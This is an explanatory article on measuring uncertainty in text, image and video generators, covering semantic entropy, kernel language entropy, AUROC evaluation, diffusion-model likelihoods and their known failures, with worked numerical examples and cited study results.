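# Measuring uncertainty in text, image and video generators: what carries over and what must be adapted

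## What does it mean for a generator to be uncertain?

A generator is a machine-learning model that produces text, images or video from a written prompt. It usually gives different outputs when run twice on the same prompt, because each run uses new random numbers. Uncertainty quantification is the attempt to measure how much one should trust these outputs. A common method is to draw several outputs, called samples, for one prompt and measure how much they differ. For language models, the best-known measure of this kind is semantic entropy, which groups samples with the same meaning before measuring their spread. Research on images and video is more recent, and there is much less of it.

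The need to measure uncertainty is similar in text, image and video, since a wrong output can look as polished as a right one. *How Confident are Video Models?* (Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar, 2025) describes a video model that was asked to show Jeff Einstein walking on a beach and instead produced a smooth, plausible video of Albert Einstein.

### A distribution over outputs

There are many plausible pictures of a horse, some more likely than others, and no single best one. *Generative Models* (Lu, 2026) uses this example to explain why the field treats generation as sampling. Training fits a probability distribution to examples of such pictures, and a prompt narrows that distribution. If x is the prompt and y is the output, the generator is a conditional distribution p(y | x), and a sample is one draw from it. For the prompt "a cat doing something" (Mei and colleagues), a video model gives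 some probability to clips of a cat jumping, some to clips of a cat eating, and so on. Each run returns one clip, so users see only samples and not the distribution itself.

A language model draws its response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024) describes the generator as a neural network plus a sampling algorithm. The network takes the prompt and the unfinished response and computes a probability for every candidate next token. The algorithm picks one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the response. These steps repeat until the algorithm picks a token that marks the end. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. If the algorithm always picks the most probable token instead (greedy decoding),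 every run on the same prompt gives the same text.

Most image and video generators start from noise. *SQuad* (Karnewar, Korzhenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes current text-to-video models as almost universally latent diffusion transformers, which engineers train in two stages. They first train a compressor, which turns a video into a much smaller grid of numbers (the latent), and a decoder, which turns the latent back into video. Then they train a second network to remove noise. They mix a clean latent z₀ with random noise ε in some proportion σ, so that z = (1 − σ)z₀ + σε, and the network learns to predict the direction ε − z₀ from the mixture and the prompt. Generation reverses this process, starting with pure noise at σ = 1. The model computes the direction, takes a small step the opposite way, and repeats until σ reaches 0, when the decoder produces the frames. The standard procedure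 for Wan 2.2, an open video model, takes 50 such steps. Image generators of this family work in much the same way, without the time dimension.

Jazbec, Wong-Toi and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, note that some sampling procedures use randomness only for the starting noise, while others add new noise at every step. In the first case, the prompt, the starting noise and the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) completely determine the output. Lu describes hybrids that build an output piece by piece, as a language model does, but produce each piece by denoising. Language models, diffusion models and these hybrids all take a prompt and return a random output, so any measure that needs only samples applies to all of them.

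### Entropy and where it comes from

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. In bits, it is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of outcome i. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has 0 bits because it always lands heads. Four equally likely outcomes give 2 bits.

In *Generating with Confidence*, Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) apply the same sum to a language model, treating each possible response as an outcome. Nobody can list all the responses, so in practice one estimates the entropy from samples. If one sorts ten samples into groups and computes the entropy from the group sizes, the result can never exceed log₂ 10, about 3.3 bits, however wide the true distribution is. For continuous quantities, an integral replaces the sum. The resulting "differential" entropy can be negative, so its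 values are useful mainly for comparison with each other.

The causes of a wide distribution are usually divided into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even with more training data. For example, the prompt "a cat doing something" doesn't specify the action, and training a video model on every cat video in existence would not make the prompt clearer. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data could reduce it. Mei and colleagues imagine a model trained only on videos of cats and dogs that receives the prompt "a lion roaring in the wild". Although the prompt is clear, the model might generate a large cat meowing in a park in one run and a cat making barking sounds in a forest in another, because its training data contained no lions.

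*Towards Understanding and Quantifying Uncertainty for Text-to-Image Generation* (Franchi, Nguyen Trong and colleagues, 2024) draws the same distinction for still images. If a user types "fis" for "fish", the model may produce a fish or a fist, and this uncertainty is aleatoric. If a model trained only on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, is asked for the Japanese politician Kishida Fumio, the uncertainty is epistemic because the model has not learned his face.

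Papers use "aleatoric" in different senses, which matters when comparing their results. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (Gupta, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the random noise that the diffusion process adds at each step. That noise follows a fixed schedule, so in this sense the prompts "a cat doing something" and "a cat napping" would have the same aleatoric uncertainty at any one step. In the sense used by Mei and colleagues, the vaguer prompt has more.

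### Comparing outputs and grading scores

Measuring how much samples differ requires a way to compare two of them, and comparing images pixel by pixel works badly. In an example from Franchi and colleagues, swapping a zebra's black and white stripes changes nearly every pixel on the animal, but the picture still shows a zebra. Researchers therefore usually compare embeddings, which are vectors that a trained network called an encoder produces from the outputs. The encoder is trained so that outputs with similar content tend to have embeddings that are close together. CLIP, an encoder for both pictures and text, appears throughout this literature.

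Cosine similarity is the usual way to compare two embeddings a and b. It is the cosine of the angle between them, a·b / (|a||b|), and equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. For instance, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. The sample spread is larger when the embeddings of repeated samples are farther apart.

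Whether a similarity score is high depends on the encoder and the material. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, embedded language models' answers to open-ended requests. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was usually above 0.8, while randomly paired answers fell between 0.1 and 0.2. A score of 0.6 would be hard to interpret without such reference points.

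A standard test of a method that gives each output or prompt an uncertainty score is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case has a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. Suppose two wrong answers have uncertainty scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers have 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is 83%.

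The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every score by ten would leave it at 83%, although the smaller scores would look reassuring. Calibration in value means that a stated uncertainty of 30% goes with an error rate of 30%. Lin and colleagues treat it as a separate problem that arises only once the ranking is informative.

### Uncertain about what?

"The model is uncertain" can mean at least three things, which papers often don't distinguish. The uncertainty may be about the prompt, one finished sample, or the model's parameters.

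Uncertainty about a prompt is a property of the whole distribution p(y | x) and exists before any output is drawn, while doubt about a sample concerns one particular output. For text, Lin and colleagues use "uncertainty" for the spread of possible responses and "confidence" for a score given to a single response. They illustrate the difference with a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The variance σ² measures uncertainty and is the same whatever value one draws, while a value's distance from the mean, in units of σ, shows how typical that value is. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same distinction using the question of France's capital. Measuring uncertainty requires the probabilities of Paris, Toulouse, Lyon and all the other answers, whereas confidence can be just the probability of "Paris".

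The distinction between uncertainty and confidence matters in practice. Lin and colleagues object that earlier work used prompt-level uncertainty scores to predict whether a particular response was correct. In their experiments, the response's own confidence score was a more reliable predictor. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) mentions the distinction but, for simplicity, treats the two terms as mostly interchangeable.

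In images and video the gap is wider, because a single output has many parts that can go wrong. Franchi and colleagues start from a prompt, whereas they observe that earlier research on images mostly started from a given picture and tested whether it was foreign to the model's training data. For video, *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) points out that S-QUBED, Mei and colleagues' method, gives one score for the whole task. C3, the method in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (2025), instead marks the doubtful regions within one generated video. A robot that plans from a predicted video needs the map of regions, while the single score is more useful to someone deciding whether to rewrite a prompt.

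There is also uncertainty about a generator's parameters, because many other settings would have fitted the training data about as well. Bayesian methods describe this uncertainty with a probability distribution over parameter settings. To measure it for an image, Jazbec and colleagues hold the starting noise fixed, draw five settings of the parameters near the trained ones, generate an image with each, and compute the entropy of the images' CLIP embeddings. If the five images agree, the choice among plausible parameters made no difference to that image. Ordinary repeated sampling instead keeps the parameters fixed and changes the noise. Gupta and colleagues argue that the variance of such samples alone cannot show whether a model lacks knowledge, since a well-trained diffusion model also produces varied samples.

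A score that measures one kind of uncertainty can still serve another purpose. Jazbec and colleagues used their parameter-based score to judge finished samples. They generated 12,000 images and kept the 10,000 with the lowest scores, which gave a better set than earlier uncertainty-based filters had. This is evidence that the two targets are related, but they can still differ. A good video model may produce a hundred different scenes for "a cat doing something", so the spread for the prompt is large. Yet one of those clips, a cat jumping onto a shelf, may be flawless, and every plausible setting of the parameters may turn its starting noise into much the same jump.

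### Variety and doubt

A generator's samples can differ because the prompt leaves details open, which is a problem for any measure that treats variation as a warning sign. Mei and colleagues list several ways to fill in the details of "a cat doing something": a black cat jumping, a cat eating on the couch, a cat meowing beside a door. All of these are what the user asked for. "A cat napping" leaves less open, so a good generator should vary less on it, though the cat's color and the furniture may still change between samples.

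Suppose a model divides its samples for the prompt "a cat doing something" equally among a cat jumping, a cat eating, a cat meowing and a cat washing. The entropy over these four groups is 2 bits. For the same prompt, another model divides its samples equally among a cat jumping, a dog jumping, an empty couch and a cat with two heads. Its entropy is also 2 bits. Entropy depends only on the probabilities of the groups, so it cannot distinguish variety that the prompt allows from uncertainty about how to satisfy the prompt.

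Ilia and Aziz make this argument for text. "What is the capital of France?" has only one correct answer, so responses that differ in meaning are good evidence of a problem. But "What is a date?" has several good answers, including a day in the calendar and a fruit. They propose a confidence measure called PROBAR, which is the share of sampled responses that a human or automatic judge considers adequate to the prompt. On the cat prompt, the first imaginary model would score 100% and the second 25%.

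In tests on OPT language models with ten samples per prompt, PROBAR had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy on both ambiguous and unambiguous prompts. However, these models are older, and the method shifts much of the difficulty to the judge, which has to recognize an adequate answer. The objection to plain spread does not depend on either limitation.

Spread can still be useful when prompts are about equally open-ended. Lin and colleagues remark that ranking such questions by total uncertainty should still reflect their ranking by epistemic uncertainty. A set of trivia questions roughly meets this condition, but a mixture of "a cat napping" and "a cat doing something" does not, and neither do the usual requests to an image or video generator. Practitioners already seem to take open-endedness into account. Those in *Beyond One Output* (2026), a study of how people compare the outputs of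 language models, wanted consistent outputs for facts and diverse ones for creative writing.

An unclear prompt can produce welcome variety or unwanted outputs, depending on what the user had in mind. If a user who wants a fish types "fis", the generator may produce a fist instead. The uncertainty is aleatoric, but every fist is a failure. The distinction between variety and doubt therefore doesn't match the one between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

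The spread of a generator's samples can be narrow even when the prompt leaves a lot open. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, with 50 responses from each. The responses formed two visible clusters, a large one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver, although the request allows almost anything. Similarly, if a video model returned a tabby asleep on a couch fifty times for "a cat doing something", its sample spread would be close to zero even though the prompt specifies almost nothing.

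## How is uncertainty about meaning measured in text?

In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced semantic entropy for factual questions with one correct answer, where disagreement among a model's answers is the clearest warning sign. They wanted to fix a flaw in ordinary entropy, which treats different wordings of the same answer as different answers. If a language model gives "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" similar probabilities, the entropy over strings rises even though both sentences give the same answer.

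### From ten answers to one number

The method sorts the sampled answers by meaning, grouping two answers together if each entails the other. One statement entails another if its truth guarantees the other's. To test for entailment, Kuhn and colleagues used a version of DeBERTa-large, a fairly small language model, trained to label a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. They attached the question to each answer because a word like "Paris" entails nothing on its own, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "The capital of France is Paris."

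The first answer starts a group. A program then compares each later answer with the first member of every existing group. If the two entail each other, the answer joins that group, and if it matches no group, it starts a new one. Ten answers require at most 45 of these two-way comparisons. Checking only one member per group is safe if equivalence is transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. An imperfect entailment model doesn't guarantee this, so the groups can depend on the order of the answers. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge the problem but saw little sign of it in their outputs.

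The next step adds up the probability in each group. If x is the question, s an answer and c a group, then

P(c | x) = Σ p(s | x), summed over the answers s in c,

and the semantic entropy is

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) ln P(c | x), summed over the groups.

In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over the three strings is 0.94 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Merging the two Paris answers gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33 nats.

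Samples rarely include every possible answer, so the probabilities of the sampled answers usually don't add up to 1. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) therefore divide each group's probability by the total over the sampled groups. They also replace each answer's log-probability with its average per token, because length alone would otherwise give long answers very low probabilities. They note that this length normalization has had some empirical success but little theoretical justification.

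Providers of closed models often return text without probabilities. For these models, Farquhar and colleagues estimate the probability of each group as its share of the samples, P(c | x) ≈ n_c / N, where n_c is the number of answers in the group and N is the number of samples. In their tests, this count-based version performed about as well as the one that uses the model's probabilities.

If ten answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" are all worded differently, their entropy as strings is ln 10 = 2.303 nats, the maximum for ten samples. If six of them name Canberra, three Sydney and one Melbourne, the entropy over meanings is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.898 nats. It would be zero if all ten named the same city, even a wrong one, because it measures only disagreement.

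Ten samples can miss a rare answer, so the count-based version tends to come out too low. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) adapt a method from ecology, where counts of species can miss rare ones. If f₁ groups have only one member, the sample covers an estimated share C = 1 − f₁/N of the distribution. In the Australian example, Melbourne is the only such group, so C = 0.9. A standard correction, the Chao–Shen estimator, multiplies each group's share by C and divides each term of the entropy by the chance that N draws would include that group. This raises the result from 0.898 to about 1.06 nats. McCabe and colleagues combined the correction with a second estimate of the number of groups. On all 20 combinations of five models and four datasets, their ten-sample estimates were closer than the plain count to a reference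 value from 100 samples.

### The founding experiments

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT models with up to 30 billion parameters, using TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and CoQA, in which the model answers questions about a supplied passage. With the largest model and ten samples per question, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 82.8% on TriviaQA and 76.7% on CoQA. This was a modest improvement over length-normalized entropy on strings, which scored 80.2% and 75.3%. Just counting the groups gave 79% and 66%. On TriviaQA, the samples fell into 3.9 groups on average when the model's answer was wrong and 1.9 when it was right.

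Farquhar and colleagues found a wider margin in a *Nature* study. They asked six models from the LLaMA, Falcon and Mistral families to answer in full sentences, and tested them on trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, search queries and school mathematics. They used GPT-3.5 instead of DeBERTa to judge entailment because its decisions agreed well with those of human raters. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 79.0%, compared with 69.1% for entropy over strings and 68.7% for a classifier trained on the models' internal states. Grouping answers by meaning may have helped more here because full sentences offer many more ways to word an answer than short phrases do.

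Farquhar and colleagues aimed to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change with the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib may sometimes give the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. Their method cannot detect a false claim that a model has learned from its training data and repeats every time.

The sampling settings also affect the result. Raising a model's temperature flattens its token probabilities, so the samples vary more. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at a temperature of 0.5. At 1.5, many answers to the CoQA questions were nonsensical mixtures of words from the passage, and the entailment test agreed with human labels only 61% of the time, compared with more than 92% at lower temperatures.

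### Degrees of similarity

Sorting answers into groups is all or nothing. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, point out that semantic entropy separates "apple" from "granny smith" just as strongly as from "house". Their measure replaces the groups with a matrix K of similarities, which has one row and one column for each answer and is scaled so that its diagonal adds up to 1. They then compute the von Neumann entropy,

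VNE(K) = −Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ,

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K, a set of numbers that here also add up to 1 and take the place of the group probabilities.

For two answers with similarity s, the diagonal entries of K are 1/2 and the other two are s/2. The eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. If the answers have nothing in common (s = 0), the entropy is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, the same as for two separate groups. If they are equivalent (s = 1), the entropy is zero. A similarity of 0.8 gives eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.33 nats, whereas hard grouping of two equally likely answers can give only 0 or 0.693 nats.

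Semantic entropy is a special case. For the ten Australian answers, the matrix has 0.1 in every cell whose row and column belong to the same group, and 0 everywhere else. Its nonzero eigenvalues are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so its entropy is again 0.898 nats. Nikitin and colleagues prove that for any grouping, there is a matrix whose entropy equals the semantic entropy.

To build the matrix, the method runs an entailment model on every pair of answers in both directions. Each direction scores 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction, and the sum of the two scores is the weight of the link between the answers. A heat kernel then calculates how far heat placed on one answer would spread through the network in a given time. Answers connected through many others therefore count as similar even if their direct link is weak.

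Kernel language entropy beat semantic entropy and the other baselines in most of 60 combinations of models and datasets. With Llama 2 70B, its AUROC was 84% on TriviaQA and 87% on biomedical questions, compared with 77% and 74% for semantic entropy. But with Falcon 40B on search queries, semantic entropy scored slightly higher, at 78% compared with 76%.

### Comparisons from 2026

More recent tests are less favorable to semantic entropy. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas et al., 2026) compared a dozen measures on 12 open models that take images as input and answer in text. The measures included P(true), the probability a model gives that its own answer is true after reading it, and token entropy, the uncertainty about the next token at the least certain point in the answer. The table gives each measure's average AUROC by answer length and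 the number of model runs it needs.

| Measure | Short answers | Sentences | Long answers | All | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel language entropy | 76% | 68% | 74% | 74% | 11 |
| Semantic entropy | 73% | 64% | 72% | 71% | 11 |
| P(true) | 69% | 72% | 72% | 71% | 2 |
| Token entropy | 75% | 64% | 57% | 67% | 2 |

Kernel language entropy was the best single measure overall, but P(true) matched semantic entropy with less than a fifth of the model runs. P(true) improved with model size, and in the largest models it outperformed the sampling methods on long answers. Ten samples usually fell into only one or two groups on multiple-choice questions, compared with five or six for free-form answers, so multiple-choice questions left little disagreement to measure.

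In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 methods for detecting false or unsupported outputs on 17 datasets. One of the simpler methods, perplexity, is based on the token probabilities of a single answer. With Llama-3.1-8B and five samples per question, semantic entropy scored lower than perplexity in seven of eight types of task. On question answering, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 62.5%, compared with 76.0% for perplexity. On mathematics, semantic entropy scored 50.9%, barely better than guessing.

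Yet Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, obtained 87.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that is also part of *OpenHalDet*. They used a different model, Gemma-3 1B, took ten samples instead of five, and reduced each worked solution to its final answer before grouping. Using only final answers may account for part of the gap, since two correct solutions can differ in many intermediate statements.

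Pishehvar and colleagues warn that a high score can mostly reflect how hard the question looks. On a set of artificial arithmetic problems, semantic entropy reached 83.0% and 86.7% in two runs. A rule based only on the number of digits and operations in the question reached 83.9% and 83.0% without running a model. On GSM8K, a difficulty score based on the number of steps in the reference solution reached only 64.9%, so semantic entropy added information about the individual problem.

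### Equivalence is already hard in text

Before they began extracting final answers, Pishehvar and colleagues asked a model for the capital of Australia. Several samples correctly named Canberra but added invented details about its region or history. A short answer doesn't entail these extra claims, so the mutual entailment test put the answers in separate groups. The entropy was at its maximum even though nearly all the samples named the same city.

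Whether extra detail matters depends on the question. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that answered "When was BSkyB's digital service launched?" once with "1998" and twice with "1 October 1998". The entailment test treated the year and the full date as different meanings, so semantic entropy wrongly flagged the answer. The year is probably enough for a trivia quiz, but a lawyer checking a contract might need the day. Kernel language entropy reduces this problem but doesn't solve it. The full date entails the year and the reverse direction is neutral, so the link between them would have a weight of 1.5 out of 2, regardless of who is asking.

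Some researchers decide which answers count as the same according to what the answers will be used for. In *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical question answering, a language model groups answers that share a "core clinical idea", such as the same diagnosis or class of drug. Two drugs from one class can therefore count as the same answer, which suits a question about the general line of treatment but not one about which drug a patient can tolerate.

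Long answers are also hard to compare because each makes many claims, and two answers may agree on only some of them. Farquhar and colleagues studied this problem using GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. Regenerating a sentence often changed its topic, for instance from family to profession, which does not show whether the original claim was true. They therefore had a language model split the biographies into 150 claims, 45 of which were false, and write questions that each claim might answer. GPT-4 answered every question three more times. They computed the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim, then averaged over the questions.

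This procedure detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true. However, Farquhar and colleagues identify poorly aimed questions as the main source of error. They also had to loosen the equivalence test, accepting two answers as the same if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. *AGSC* (2026) instead splits long responses into sentences and clusters the sentences' embeddings by theme. A sentence can belong partly to several clusters, but the clustering can still become unstable where themes overlap.

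Embeddings can also replace entailment for short answers. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) turns each answer into a vector with SimCSE, a sentence encoder, and clusters the vectors before computing the entropy. Directional concentration uncertainty does not cluster the vectors and instead measures how closely they point in the same direction. These methods avoid the strictness of entailment, but they work only if the encoder separates answers that differ in the relevant fact.

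### Is the comparison the bottleneck?

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) argue in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* that researchers have focused on the wrong part of the method. They write every measure in this family as U = F(S), where S holds a similarity score for each pair of answers and F turns those scores into one number. Most new work changes F and computes S with a model built for another task.

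Four tests, each with 1,000 pairs of answers, measured how well these borrowed comparisons work. A general-purpose sentence encoder gave an average similarity of 0.91 to contradictory answers that differed only in the key fact. Comparing a language model's internal states gave 0.87 for contradictory answers with the same ending, such as "Paris is the capital" and "Madrid is the capital". Entailment models instead scored pairs of correct answers too low. The average was only 0.29 when the two answers differed greatly in length, and 0.27 when one was a full sentence and the other just the name.

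Hoche and colleagues then trained an encoder for the purpose. They sampled answers to real search queries from Llama-3.1-8B and had another language model mark each one right or wrong. Two right answers to the same question should agree, and a right answer should disagree with a wrong one, so these marks supply training examples without anyone labeling pairs for equivalence. The encoder reads each answer together with its question. For a right answer a, another right answer p and a wrong answer n, training minimizes

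max(0, a·n − a·p + 0.2),

where the letters stand for the answers' embeddings, scaled to length 1. The loss is zero once the two right answers are more similar than the right and wrong ones by at least 0.2.

They substituted this encoder into seven existing measures and tested them on 18 combinations of models and datasets, none of which they had used in training. Some of the models took images as input, but all answered in text. Performance improved in 120 of 126 cases. The average AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 61.0% to 72.6%, and that of kernel language entropy from 67.7% to 75.6%. Comparing answers also became about 30 times faster, because the encoder processes each answer once while an entailment model must process every pair.

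Switching from semantic entropy to kernel language entropy, while keeping the entailment model, gained 6.7 percentage points. Replacing the entailment model with the new encoder, while keeping semantic entropy, gained 11.6. With the new encoder, the gap between the two formulas shrank to 3 points. This supports the argument that the comparison method matters more than the formula, although the formula still makes a difference.

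The gain could be smaller over a stronger judge, because the original versions of semantic entropy and kernel language entropy in this experiment used a dedicated entailment model, whereas Farquhar and colleagues preferred GPT-3.5. The encoder also learned from correctness labels, so some of its advantage might come from recognizing what correct answers look like. However, Hoche and colleagues report that the encoder also groups identical wrong answers together, which suggests that it did learn something about agreement.

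### What the method needs

Semantic entropy depends on four things that short factual questions usually provide:

- Many cheap samples. Ten are usual, and fewer may be enough: on GSM8K, Pishehvar and colleagues measured an AUROC of 79.1% with three samples, 86.5% with five and 86.2% with ten.
- A test of equivalence. Some procedure has to decide whether two outputs mean the same thing. If it splits equivalent answers the entropy comes out too high, and if it merges different ones the entropy comes out too low.
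- A question that fixes what matters. "What is the capital of Australia?" makes the city relevant and its history irrelevant. When Hoche and colleagues retrained their encoder without the question, the average AUROC of their best measure fell from 75.9% to 74.2%, with a drop in all 18 combinations.
- An answer that can be marked right or wrong. The entropy itself doesn't require this, but an AUROC does. For TriviaQA, Kuhn and colleagues could mark answers by their overlap with a reference answer, and this agreed with human marking 96% of the time. Long answers are harder to mark, and Seifi and colleagues note that a single wrong claim may cause a judge to reject the whole response.

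## Why not read the uncertainty off the model's own probabilities?

Semantic entropy needs several samples and a test of whether they are equivalent. Token probabilities need neither, because a language model already computes them as it writes. Hoche and colleagues average the entropy at each token over the whole answer. This method takes a single run, but it measures uncertainty about the next token rather than about meaning.

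For factual questions this can be enough. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, combine the average token entropy h̄ of an answer with the highest one, h_max:

CES = √(F(h̄) · F(h_max)),

where F(h) is the share of tokens in sound answers whose entropy is at most h. Across ten language models and eight sets of questions, this one-run score detected false answers about as well as methods that need five or more samples. A similar number for images and video would spare researchers the work of comparing samples.

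### The likelihood of an image

Most image and video generators don't supply a probability for their outputs. These outputs are continuous, so a diffusion model defines a density, which is probability per unit of volume. The density at a particular picture is that picture's likelihood. The denoising steps don't compute this likelihood, because the network predicts only a direction in which to move the noisy picture.

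For samplers that add new noise at every step, researchers usually settle for a lower bound on the log-likelihood. They add noise to the finished picture, measure how well the network predicts that noise, and convert the errors into the bound. If the sampler uses randomness only for the starting noise, they can calculate the likelihood itself. Denoising moves every point in the space of pictures a little, and where it squeezes neighboring points together, the density rises. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, add up these changes:

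log p₀(y) = log p₁(ε) + ∫₀¹ div f(zₜ, t) dt.

Here ε is the starting noise that leads to picture y, p₁ is the known density of the noise, and zₜ is the picture at noise level t. The function f gives the movement from picture to noise, and its divergence, div f, is how fast that movement spreads nearby points apart.

Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) report in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* that calculating the divergence requires derivatives that take roughly twice as much computation as an ordinary run of the network. They also found that a sampler that adds noise at every step can keep a running estimate of the log-likelihood with no extra computation. The estimate is somewhat too high on average, but its correlation with the calculated value was above 0.99 on two models of small images. The computation required is therefore no longer the main objection to using likelihoods.

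### What the likelihood describes

The zebra with inverted stripes shows a more serious problem. Let black be 0 and white be 1. Inverting the stripes changes every pixel on the animal by 1, while a plain gray horse in the same pose, with a value of 0.5 everywhere, differs from either zebra by only 0.5 per pixel. Measured by pixel values, the horse is closer to each zebra than the zebras are to each other. Franchi and colleagues point out that even small changes in contrast or brightness, which don't alter the content, could change the likelihood a great deal.

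Karczewski and colleagues altered the sampler in diffusion models of faces, churches and everyday objects to seek out the pictures to which the models assign the highest likelihood. The sampler produced blurry pictures and cartoon-like drawings, although the training data contained no cartoons. They also blurred photographs of faces, which always raised the likelihood, and stronger blur raised it more.

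They then compared likelihood with the size of each picture as a PNG file, a format that compresses simple pictures into fewer bytes. Across 1,344 pictures, the correlation between likelihood and file size was 97%, with smaller files getting higher likelihoods. Six in seven of these pictures were blurred, which probably strengthened the relationship. Still, the result suggests that a picture of a cat on a white blanket would get a higher likelihood than one of the same cat in tall grass, however well the generator had drawn either one.

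This weakness was already known from older image models. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles. Glow is a flow model, which turns noise into pictures through reversible steps, so its likelihoods can be computed exactly. The researchers expected Glow to give low likelihoods to SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers that it had never seen.

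Glow, trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, assigned higher probability to pictures of house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 photographs. The house numbers scored 2.389 bits per dimension and the photographs 3.464, where lower means more probable. Each picture has 3,072 color values, so the average difference was about 3,300 bits per picture. A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise assigned higher probability to handwritten digits. When Glow was trained on house numbers instead, it did not assign higher probability to CIFAR-10. Two other kinds of generator also failed, including PixelCNN, which produces a picture one value at a time, much as a language model writes tokens.

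A follow-up, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), explained the result by the difference between likely and typical outcomes. Suppose a coin lands heads nine times in ten and someone tosses it 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, about 3.5 billion times more probable than any particular sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails. But there are about 17 trillion sequences with 10 tails, so a typical run contains some tails, and 100 heads would be suspicious. Similarly, a very simple picture can have a high density but be nothing like what the model normally produces. The follow-up therefore tests whether a picture's likelihood is typical for the model, not whether it is high. This test caught the foreign pictures in several of the difficult cases.

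Better models did not remove the problem. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) noted that it arises particularly when the new data are "simpler" than the training set. *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models* (2022) reported that a newer flow model gave very high likelihoods to sketches and other kinds of images rare in its training data. Ding and colleagues found that a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 still rated the house numbers as more likely than CIFAR-10 images.

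Ding and colleagues attribute this failure to the use of pixels, because pictures that are close in pixel space tend to share colors and textures, but not necessarily content. They therefore turned each picture into an embedding and trained a small diffusion model on the embeddings alone. With the encoder DINOv2, the likelihood of an embedding distinguished ImageNet photographs from four other image collections with an average AUROC of 93.2%. With another encoder, MAE, the average was only 63.8%. The distance to the nearest training embeddings worked about as well as the likelihood, with 93.1% for DINOv2 and 66.6% for MAE. Most of the success therefore seems to come from the encoder rather than from calculating a density.

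### Entropy without groups

Even a perfect likelihood would not give an entropy like the one over groups of answers. Averaging −log p(y | x) over a generator's samples estimates its differential entropy,

h = −∫ p(y | x) log₂ p(y | x) dy.

A number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 has a density of 1. Since log₂ 1 = 0, its entropy is 0 bits, although the number is far from certain. If the interval has length 1/2, the density must be 2 for the total probability to be 1, so the entropy is −log₂ 2 = −1 bit.

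Dividing both intervals into cells of width 0.001 gives 1,000 and 500 equally likely outcomes, with ordinary entropies of 9.97 and 8.97 bits. Both entropies are now positive and still differ by 1 bit. But both grow without limit as the cells get narrower, so only the difference is meaningful.

Differential entropy also depends on the units. Halving every value turns the longer interval into the shorter one, and the first entropy into the second. In general, multiplying a variable by a constant a adds log₂ |a| bits to its differential entropy. For a picture with 3,072 color values, storing each on a scale from 0 to 0.5 instead of 0 to 1 lowers the entropy by 3,072 bits without changing what anyone sees. Entropy over groups is never negative, and it doesn't depend on the names or numbers given to the groups.

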